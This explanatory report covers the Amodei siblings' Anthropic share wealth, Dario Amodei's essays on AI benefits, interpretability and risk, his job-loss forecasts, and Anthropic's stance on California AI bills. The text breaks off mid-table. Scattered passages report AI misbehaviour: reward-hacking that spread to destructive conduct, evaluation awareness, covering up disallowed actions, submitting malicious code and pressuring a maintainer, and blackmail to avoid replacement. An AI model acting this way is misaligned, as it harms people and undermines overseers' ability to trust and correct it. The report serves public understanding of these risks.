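# Dario and Daniela Amodei's Anthropic fortunes, policy positions and statements on AI risk

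## Who the Amodeis are and what their Anthropic shares are worth

Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister, and two of the seven founders of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Dario, the chief executive, began in biophysics research and moved into machine learning through Stanford, Baidu and Google Brain. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, he became vice president of research and helped lead work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Celebrity Net Worth. Daniela also held a senior role there. They left over concerns that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft would compromise safety, according to Fortune's *Dario and Daniela Amodei*, and launched Anthropic in 2021 with five other former OpenAI staff.

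Daniela is now Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Hinchliffe (2026) writes in *After Anthropic's IPO, Daniela Amodei is now the world's 15th richest woman* that she oversees safety, trust, and much of the commercial strategy and daily management. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public.

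### Counting the shares

The S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 gave the first public count of its founders' shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports from the filing's ownership table that Dario held 240,637,980 shares and Daniela 241,408,940 as of 30 September. The other five founders held between 232 million and 244 million each, and Dario, the chief executive, had the sixth-largest holding of the seven.

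Anthropic did not state its total number of shares, so Lichtenberg calculated it from another figure. Anthropic had put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund and described them as 5% of its fully diluted shares on 30 June, meaning all the shares that would exist if every option, stock award and convertible note became stock. That gives a total of about 16.9 billion shares, of which each sibling holds a little over 1.4%.

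Dario's and Daniela's share counts each include stock they do not yet hold, in the form of 2,185,400 options and 639,500 restricted stock units that vest within 60 days of the table's date. Restricted stock units are shares promised to staff on a schedule. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value is the market price minus that fixed price, which the table omits. The resulting error is small because options make up less than 1% of either holding. Daniela's count also includes about 264,500 options and stock units belonging to her spouse, worth about $22 million at the listing price.

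The filing lists about 245 million shares for Dario, but 4.6 million of them are in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donor gives up ownership and then recommends grants. He still votes those shares by proxy. Lichtenberg rightly leaves them out of his wealth. Counting them would move him from sixth place to first.

### What the shares have been worth

The earliest usable price comes from the Series H funding round of spring 2026, in which investors paid $589.0095 for each preferred share. Anthropic split its common stock ten for one in September, so each of those preferred shares now converts into ten common shares. That works out to $58.90 per common share, which values each sibling's shares at about $14.2 billion.

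Anthropic went public in November, two months after Dario called for slowing AI development. It set the share price at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed, and trading opened the next morning at $111.50 (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Daniela told the Nasdaq audience that one reason for going public was to "have more people invested in building AI well".

Both siblings sold a small part of their stakes in the IPO. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each founder sold 3.38 million shares for about $280 million. That matches the closing announcement by Anthropic (2026), which says existing holders supplied 23,648,646 of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering, or exactly 3,378,378 for each of seven founders. At $74, the middle of the marketed range, each founder's shares would have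 sold for $250 million, so the founders had probably settled on that round sum before the price went up.

The first two rows below multiply each price by the count in the S-1. The later rows subtract the shares that each sibling sold.

| Date | Price per share | Dario | Daniela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series H round, spring 2026 | $58.90 | $14.17 billion | $14.22 billion |
| Listing price, 18 November | $83.00 | $19.97 billion | $20.04 billion |
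| First-day close, 19 November | $97.17 | $23.05 billion | $23.13 billion |
| Low point, week of 23 November | $73.85 | $17.52 billion | $17.58 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $25.26 billion | $25.34 billion |
| 9:47 a.m., 4 December | $114.44 | $27.15 billion | $27.24 billion |

A $1 change in the share price moves each sibling's fortune by a little under $240 million, which explains most of the variation in press estimates. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) used the $83 listing price. On 20 November, Quiroz-Gutierrez also estimated $20 billion, using that afternoon's price of about $85, while Hinchliffe put Daniela's fortune at $24 billion. Hinchliffe's estimate is closer to the value at the previous evening's close, when Daniela's shares were worth $23.1 billion. Adding $280 million in sale proceeds gives $23.4 billion before tax.

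The November low and the 30 November close both come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a news aggregator's summary that cites CNBC for the close. The mid-morning price for 4 December comes from *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, a news flash from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost). The stock had touched $124.17 earlier that morning and then dropped. The 4 December close is less certain. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026) reports that the shares finished up 4.1% at a record, which would mean a close near $126 and almost $30 billion per sibling. But the article gives no closing price and is labelled as AI-generated, so $106.45 remains the last firm close.

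Apart from the sale proceeds, these sums are paper wealth, the market value of unsold shares. A lockup, the usual contractual ban on selling shares after a listing, applies to the founders for up to 365 days from 18 November. Canelakes notes that the lockup could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and that some of the founders' shares may be released for sale around day 180.

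### Why earlier estimates were so far apart

Before the S-1, compilers of billionaire lists had to estimate the founders' stakes. Forbes estimated in May 2026 that each founder owned just over 1.7% of Anthropic, worth about $16.4 billion. Chaudhary (2026) reported in *Wealth of 7 Anthropic co-founders surges to $15.5 billion each* that by 5 June Forbes had lowered its estimate to a little over 1.6%, or about $15.5 billion. Bloomberg assumed less than 1%, or about $8 billion each, according to NDTV and Oninvest. All three estimates used the $965 billion valuation from the Series H round.

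Against the $14.2 billion that the filing supports at that round's price, the magazine's May estimate was about 16% too high and its June estimate 9% too high. Bloomberg's was 44% too low. (Multiplying 1.4% by $965 billion gives slightly less than $14.2 billion, because $965 billion at $58.90 a share implies 16.4 billion shares, fewer than the 16.9 billion in the fully diluted count for the end of June.)

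The founders' stakes are hard to estimate mainly because a private company need not publish who owns it, and Anthropic's spokesperson declined to discuss them. Outsiders have to assume a founding share and reduce it for each later funding round, because each round issues new stock and dilutes existing holders, so small errors accumulate. In January 2025, when Anthropic was expected to be valued at about $60 billion, the magazine estimated that each founder owned more than 2%, worth at least $1.2 billion. That may well have been right at the time. A year later its figure was $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which did not yet account for another fundraising round.

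The price is also uncertain. Lichtenberg calls a private-round price only a rough guide, because the Series H investors bought preferred stock, which has rights that the founders' common stock lacks. Private shares also don't trade daily, so one negotiated price has to serve for months. $58.90 could therefore have been too high for a founder's share, but public investors paid 41% more within half a year.

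### Two share counts behind one company

Reports of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, sometimes within a single article. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) values the company at briefly above $2 trillion after the opening and $1.27 trillion by the close. But the share price fell only 13%, from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close. The $2 trillion figure requires about 18 billion shares and the $1.27 trillion figure about 13.1 billion, so the first uses the fully diluted share count and the second uses only shares outstanding.

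The $1.3 trillion valuation in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) fits the lower share count, and the $1.75 trillion in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) fits the higher one. The higher count, about 18.4 billion, is the sum of June's 16.9 billion shares, the 1.1 billion new shares that Anthropic sold to the public and the 313 million it sold privately to seven technology companies. Staff pay accounts for much of the difference between the two counts, since Cameron puts employees' unexercised options at around 1.8 billion and their other stock awards at over 1.1 billion.

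Comparing valuations based on different share counts can hide a large move in the stock. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), from the Chinese paper National Business Daily, put the company at $1.57 trillion on 3 December. The shares had risen 43% from the listing price, but this valuation was only slightly above the $1.5 trillion reported at that price because the earlier figure was fully diluted and the later one was not.

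The siblings' wealth does not depend on any of this, because it is the number of shares they hold times the share price. Multiplying a percentage by a headline valuation can give the wrong figure. For example, 1.4% of $1.27 trillion is $18 billion, about $5 billion less than each sibling's shares were worth at the first close. After the listing, each holds roughly 1.3% of the fully diluted shares, or 1.8% of the outstanding shares.

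### Votes without money, money without votes

Anthropic's founders have much more voting power than a stake of that size would normally give them. Just before the listing, the company arranged to issue a single Class F share to a limited liability company whose members are the seven founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally and has no economic rights. The ordinary Class A shares, including those the public bought, carry the other 49.9%.

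Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google owns 13.4%, both as Class N shares, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Class N shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. Amazon's stake is about eight times the size of Dario's or Daniela's.

The founders' majority in the general vote does not give them control of the board. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of stock with the power to elect and remove most of the directors. According to Zinner, the Trust chooses four of the seven directors and the general vote fills the other three. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. One of the five trustee seats was vacant at the time of the listing.

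How much the Trust restrains the founders is debatable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the Trust despite its board majority. He expects the Trust to take over once enough founders have left, and thinks it is better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

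Founders can keep this power after parting with nearly all their stock. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a founder can part with up to 98% of the Class A stock they owned when Anthropic went public and still belong to the company that holds the Class F share. For either sibling, the remaining 2% is fewer than five million shares.

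### The promise to give most of it away

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. The pledge drew press attention in January 2026, when Dario described it in an essay that also warned about concentrated wealth. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes an October announcement in which Anthropic dates the pledge to the company's founding. Early coverage described the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth, but the S-1 refers only to "personal equity in Anthropic".

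In the filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. The money could go directly to charities, or to private foundations and donor-advised funds, which may hold it for years. Canelakes points out that donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement.

The Associated Press valued the seven pledges together at $112 billion at the listing price. Dario's and Daniela's pledges were worth about $16 billion each at that price, and about $20 billion each at the 30 November close. If they kept their pledges in full, each would still have about $5 billion in stock at the 30 November price and a say over the Class F share.

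The visible giving so far is small by comparison. Dario's 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds were worth about $380 million at the listing price, just under 2% of his original holding. He no longer owns them, but how much has reached working charities is not public. No similar transfer by Daniela has come to light, but that is weak evidence that she has given nothing. Dario's gift appears in the ownership table because he kept the voting rights, and shares given away with their voting rights would not appear there.

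Anthropic's corporate giving is separate from its founders' pledges. Both the fund that holds the 846.8 million shares and the program that matches employees' stock donations belong to the company. The widely quoted estimate of $156 billion for Anthropic's charitable commitments excludes the founders' pledges.

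## What the essays and forecasts say about AI's benefits, dangers and effect on jobs

Dario described the 80% pledge in the last of three long essays that set out most of what he expects from AI. The first, from 2024, is about benefits. The second is about how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI model, and the third is about dangers, including mass job loss. The essays are Dario's alone, and Daniela has given her views on AI mostly in interviews.

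### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a model can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer and work alone on a task for weeks. Millions of copies can run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that had been open for decades, one of the abilities he listed.

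He doesn't expect such a system to transform everything at once, and he borrows an idea from economics to explain why. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence if something else is holding it back. Dario lists five such bottlenecks:

- The physical world has its own speed, and nobody can hurry a cell culture much.
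- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster sees only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and ethics restrict what people and well-behaved AI systems will do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

His case that AI could speed up biology starts from his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could serve as a general gene-editing tool. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems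 could pursue many at once.

Dario guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very skeptical of getting 100 years' worth in one year, since experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. He argues that clinical trials, which look like an obvious obstacle, are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

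Dario expects the results to include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a drop of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. The lifespan forecast has the weakest support. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. But as he acknowledges, that gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and slowing aging is a different problem.

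The 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, so the forecast can't yet be proved wrong. If powerful AI had arrived in 2026, the period would end between 2031 and 2036. Dario returned to the subject on the morning of the stock market listing, when he told the Nasdaq audience about his father, for whom a medical breakthrough came too late (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*).

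### A brain scan for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario writes that outsiders are often surprised to learn that the people who build AI models don't know how they work. Programmers write the instructions in an ordinary program, but training produces a model like Claude as billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and no one can say exactly why it picks one word over another. Dario traces many of AI's risks to this lack of understanding. Developers can't rule out harmful behavior they can't predict, and they find the tricks that get past a model's safeguards only by trial and error.

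Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is computing, and why, by examining its internal workings. Early work on image models found single artificial neurons that responded to one recognizable thing, such as a car. Language models were harder to interpret because they represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Anthropic and other groups then found that a signal-processing technique, the sparse autoencoder, could identify combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to a single concept.

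Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Dario thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so Anthropic had found perhaps 3% of the total. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see what changes. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They can trace how features trigger one another, too. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates "Texas" and then "Austin".

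Dario compares the long-run aim of interpretability to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, try to correct them and scan again to see whether the correction was working, as a doctor might when treating a patient with a drug. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Dario also bet strongly that a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose even very advanced systems, would exist within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035).

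In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-term agenda of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors built on these tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

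The 2027 goal is still compatible with this change in principle, because detecting problems doesn't require a full understanding of the model, and detection is now much of the team's work. But if the monitors can't yet serve as a main defense, detecting problems "reliably" looks very ambitious even for the end of 2027. The change weakens the longer-term bet more, because a scan that fully reveals a model's workings is close to the agenda the team has moved away from. Smith and colleagues described a similar turn at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

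The need for such tools has grown. In April 2025 Dario wrote that nobody had solid evidence of AI deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings. Lindsey now cites cyber exploits directed at real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so human reviewers who read that reasoning will miss more.

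### Five kinds of danger

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared in one country around 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief" that AI this capable was a year or two away. He was more careful himself, giving it a decent chance of arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few.

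**Loss of control.** Dario thinks AI could turn on people even though developers train it to obey, but he doesn't think training will inevitably produce systems that seize power. He considers the argument for that view, which is about incentives, too vague to count as proof. His own worry is that training will go wrong in odd ways that nobody foresees. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then became destructive in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite the cheating. This apparently worked because Claude no longer treated cheating as a sign of bad character.

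Testing before release may miss such faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested, and when researchers altered the internals of a test model so that it no longer detected the evaluation, it behaved worse. Dario proposes better training, interpretability, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and laws requiring every leading company to disclose such problems. Training centers on a "constitution", a document of values that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. He described training Claude to almost never go against the spirit of this document as a feasible goal for 2026.

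Anthropic did not clearly meet that goal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, and newer Claude models attacked less often.

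**Mass killing by individuals.** Few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one, because people with the necessary training tend to have stable lives and a lot to lose. Dario fears that AI will give expert help to angry people who lack that training. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. He takes seriously the objection that most disturbed individuals lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but considers this flimsy protection. Anthropic runs filters that block weapons-related answers, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Dario also wants mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genes, citing an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

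Dario warns that AI could be used to seize power, since drone armies, mass surveillance and personalized propaganda could let a government rule without its people's cooperation. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies, including his own. He would deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, but he considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate for any government.

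**Economic disruption.** Besides job losses, Dario Amodei expects fortunes well into the trillions of dollars and fears that their owners could control policy. He supports higher taxes on the rich, possibly aimed at AI companies, and tells billionaires that if they don't help design a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

**Indirect effects.** The last group covers other disruptions caused by very fast change. His examples include unstable attempts to enhance human intelligence, people letting an AI system direct their every move, and a loss of purpose once human work has little economic value.

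Dario Amodei wrote that stopping AI or even substantially slowing it was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian states would keep developing it. Eight months later, he was calling for a slowdown.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

Dario made his best-known forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the warning that September at an Axios event in Washington. According to *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025), all 20 chief executives Axios had spoken to privately by then said they were scaling back their hiring plans.

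The January 2026 essay keeps the forecast's figures of half the jobs and one to five years but omits the unemployment range. Dario writes in one place that AI could "displace" these jobs and in another that it will "disrupt" them, which may not mean that they disappear.

Economists usually object that machines have always replaced some work and people have always found more. Dario accepts this history. When machines did 90% of a farmer's work, each farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and productivity kept rising. Once machines did nearly all of it, people left for factories and later for offices. He would bet "pretty strongly" against the same outcome this time because AI is improving faster than earlier technologies, covers most mental work at once, and tends to overtake less able workers first, and because developers quickly fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave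 people something to do.

The second reason is more important to the argument. Speed alone would make the transition more painful, but people could still find new work afterward. If AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, people may have no other jobs to move to. Some economists answer that comparative advantage would still protect workers, because it pays to hire people for the tasks where AI's lead is smallest, even if AI is better at everything. Dario replies that this fails when the gap is large enough. If AI is a thousand times faster at a task, an hour of human work is worth no more than 3.6 seconds of computing, and checking that work could easily cost more.

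He also concedes that companies adopt technology slowly, which is why his range extends to five years even though he expects powerful AI sooner. His forecasts about programming show the effect of slow adoption. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By January 2026 he was saying this was true of some engineers, including some at Anthropic. The forecast was roughly right for Anthropic but too early for most other companies.

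By 5 December 2026, just over 18 months of the original window had passed, or 30% of the full five years. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, slightly lower than when he gave the warning, but hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people employers ordinarily lay off or discharge each month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to datacenters is 319,000 jobs above trend.

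Neither figure is a good test of the forecast, because a company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, and the national unemployment rate combines new graduates with everyone else. Hiring would stall in the early stages of Dario's scenario, but it also stalls in an ordinary slowdown. Still, for all of the 2025 warning to come true, unemployment would have to rise by at least six percentage points by May 2030, and that rise has not begun.

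In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a long essay on X arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) described this as in sharp tension with Dario's warnings and noted that his framing had shifted considerably over the previous year. The two positions are compatible, because McCrory's finding concerns the past and Dario had already written in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Still, more than a year into the period Dario's forecast covers, Anthropic's own economist saw no early sign of the predicted surge.

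### The odds of disaster, and two kinds of critic

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario gives no probability of catastrophe and writes only that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. On the Logan Bartlett Show in 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. At the Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He didn't define that phrase, so the figure isn't an estimate of the odds of human extinction, and the two answers may not describe the same event.

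Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks Dario is far too alarming. In Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Dario says about AI, and argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive. Dario expects AI to break that historical pattern. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has an obvious interest in keeping people calm about it. Quartz pointed to Dario's own financial interest, describing the January essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Predicting that AI will be immensely powerful can help an AI company raise money, though forecasting mass unemployment also invites taxes and regulation.

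Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked much of the essay but objected that Dario caricatures people who are more worried than he is and asks for too little action. The second complaint is stronger. In January Dario wanted governments to begin mainly with disclosure rules and wait for firmer evidence before going further, a modest request from someone who had recently given a one-in-four chance of things going very badly. He has since moved toward his critics by proposing mandatory model testing and calling for a slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, also thought the remedies deserved more attention than the warnings, many of which Dario had been making for years.

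### What Daniela has said

Daniela's public statements are more about how to run an AI company than about when powerful AI will arrive. At a WIRED event in December 2025, she argued that customers want safe products, so the market will reward companies that provide them. She compared Anthropic's publication of its models' failures to a carmaker releasing crash-test results. Dario is less confident that commercial incentives favor safety. In his January essay, he warns that commercial competition will make it harder to focus on the risk of losing control of AI, and concludes that only legislation can solve the problem.

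In an interview with ABC News in early 2026, Daniela, who studied literature, said that the humanities would be "more important than ever" and that Anthropic looks for people who communicate well and are kind and curious. Her emphasis is more hopeful than her brother's but doesn't contradict him, since she was describing which skills will keep their value, not how many jobs will remain. Only Dario has forecast 10–20% unemployment and given the 25% odds.

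Daniela Amodei has been cautious about the pace of progress. She told CNBC in January 2026 that the exponential "continues until it doesn't", adding that each year Anthropic's staff had expected it to slow and had so far been wrong. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that both siblings rang the Nasdaq bell on 19 November 2026. Daniela spoke there about getting more people invested in the work.

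## Anthropic's positions on SB 1047, SB 53 and federal limits on state AI laws

In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to soften an AI safety bill. Two years later it was asking Congress for a law that would let the government block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's own. These positions are the company's or Dario's, and Daniela's contribution to them is not public.

### A hesitant letter on SB 1047

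State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. No model known at the time was that large. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. An analysis by the California Assembly also lists outside audits, a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and enforcement by the state attorney general.

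In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The company wanted the state to prescribe less in advance and rely more on punishing developers whose carelessness led to disaster. Its main requests were:

- Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could sue only over a missing safety plan, false statements about the plan, or an imminent catastrophe.
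- After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.
- The bill would no longer create the Frontier Model Division, regulate the pricing of computing power, or make cloud companies check the identity of large customers.
- Whistleblower protection would cover only false statements about the safety plan and failures to follow it.

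The first request mattered most because liability after the fact is a weak deterrent in the worst cases. A company can't lose more than it owns, no matter how many people die.

Wiener accepted part of the list in August. He dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, but he kept the outside audits and customer checks. He said the changes addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

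In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new version of the bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". Anthropic said the bill would make developers write safety plans and be honest about them, and would encourage research on reducing risk, but it still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous". The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, though many people remember it as an endorsement. Google, Meta and OpenAI had raised objections to the bill, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

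Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security.

Dario gave his own account in a long post on X, which the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 published in translation on 7 December (*一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*, 2026). He writes that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company became neutral, and that Anthropic, with about 500 staff, did not count as large. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions, writing most of the amendment letter and trying to soften the other companies' opposition. He also phoned Newsom. He thinks safety advocates unintentionally strengthened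 the coalition against regulation by pushing too strong a bill. His claim about the veto fits the industry's objections at the time. His claim about safety advocates is harder to check, because investors hostile to regulation had their own reasons to organize.

### SB 53 and disclosure

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 demands much less of developers, but it also singles out the largest models, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's objection to regulating by size can't fully explain the veto.

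Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and regularly send summaries to the state of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules and a far smaller share for Anthropic.

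Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one. It also argued that developers already published much of the information the bill required, and that competition might tempt them to stop.

SB 53 does not require outside audits, shutdown or customer checks, and it does not oblige developers to withhold an unreasonably dangerous model. Dario responds in the December post to critics who call the bill watered down. He says that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which contributed to the bill, and that Wiener had to compromise to bring a second large AI company to at least a neutral position.

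### The attempt to stop state laws for ten years

While California was considering SB 53, Congress came close to making it unenforceable. The budget bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except laws that treat AI like any other technology or make it easier to deploy. Such a ban is a form of preemption, in which a federal law or rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on the same matter.

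Dario criticized the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He began by describing an Anthropic test in which Claude threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being replaced. He argued that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year freeze with no federal rules would leave both the states and Washington unable to respond. He proposed a national transparency standard instead. It would require developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they did to address those risks before release.

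In mid-2025, Dario also wrote that a federal disclosure standard could replace state laws once it was in place.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Dario's article was a small part of a broad campaign that included state officials from both parties. Senators such as Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children and artists.

Supporters of preemption failed again that autumn when they tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

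The next proposal came in June 2026, when two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that offered federal AI rules in return for a three-year preemption of state laws, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

### The turn to mandatory testing

That June, Dario Amodei said disclosure was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Transparency would provide the evidence for better laws later. He thought that evidence now existed, above all in Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation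 Administration, with outside testing before release and the power to ground a model that fails.

Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside the essay. The table compares it with the two California bills.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
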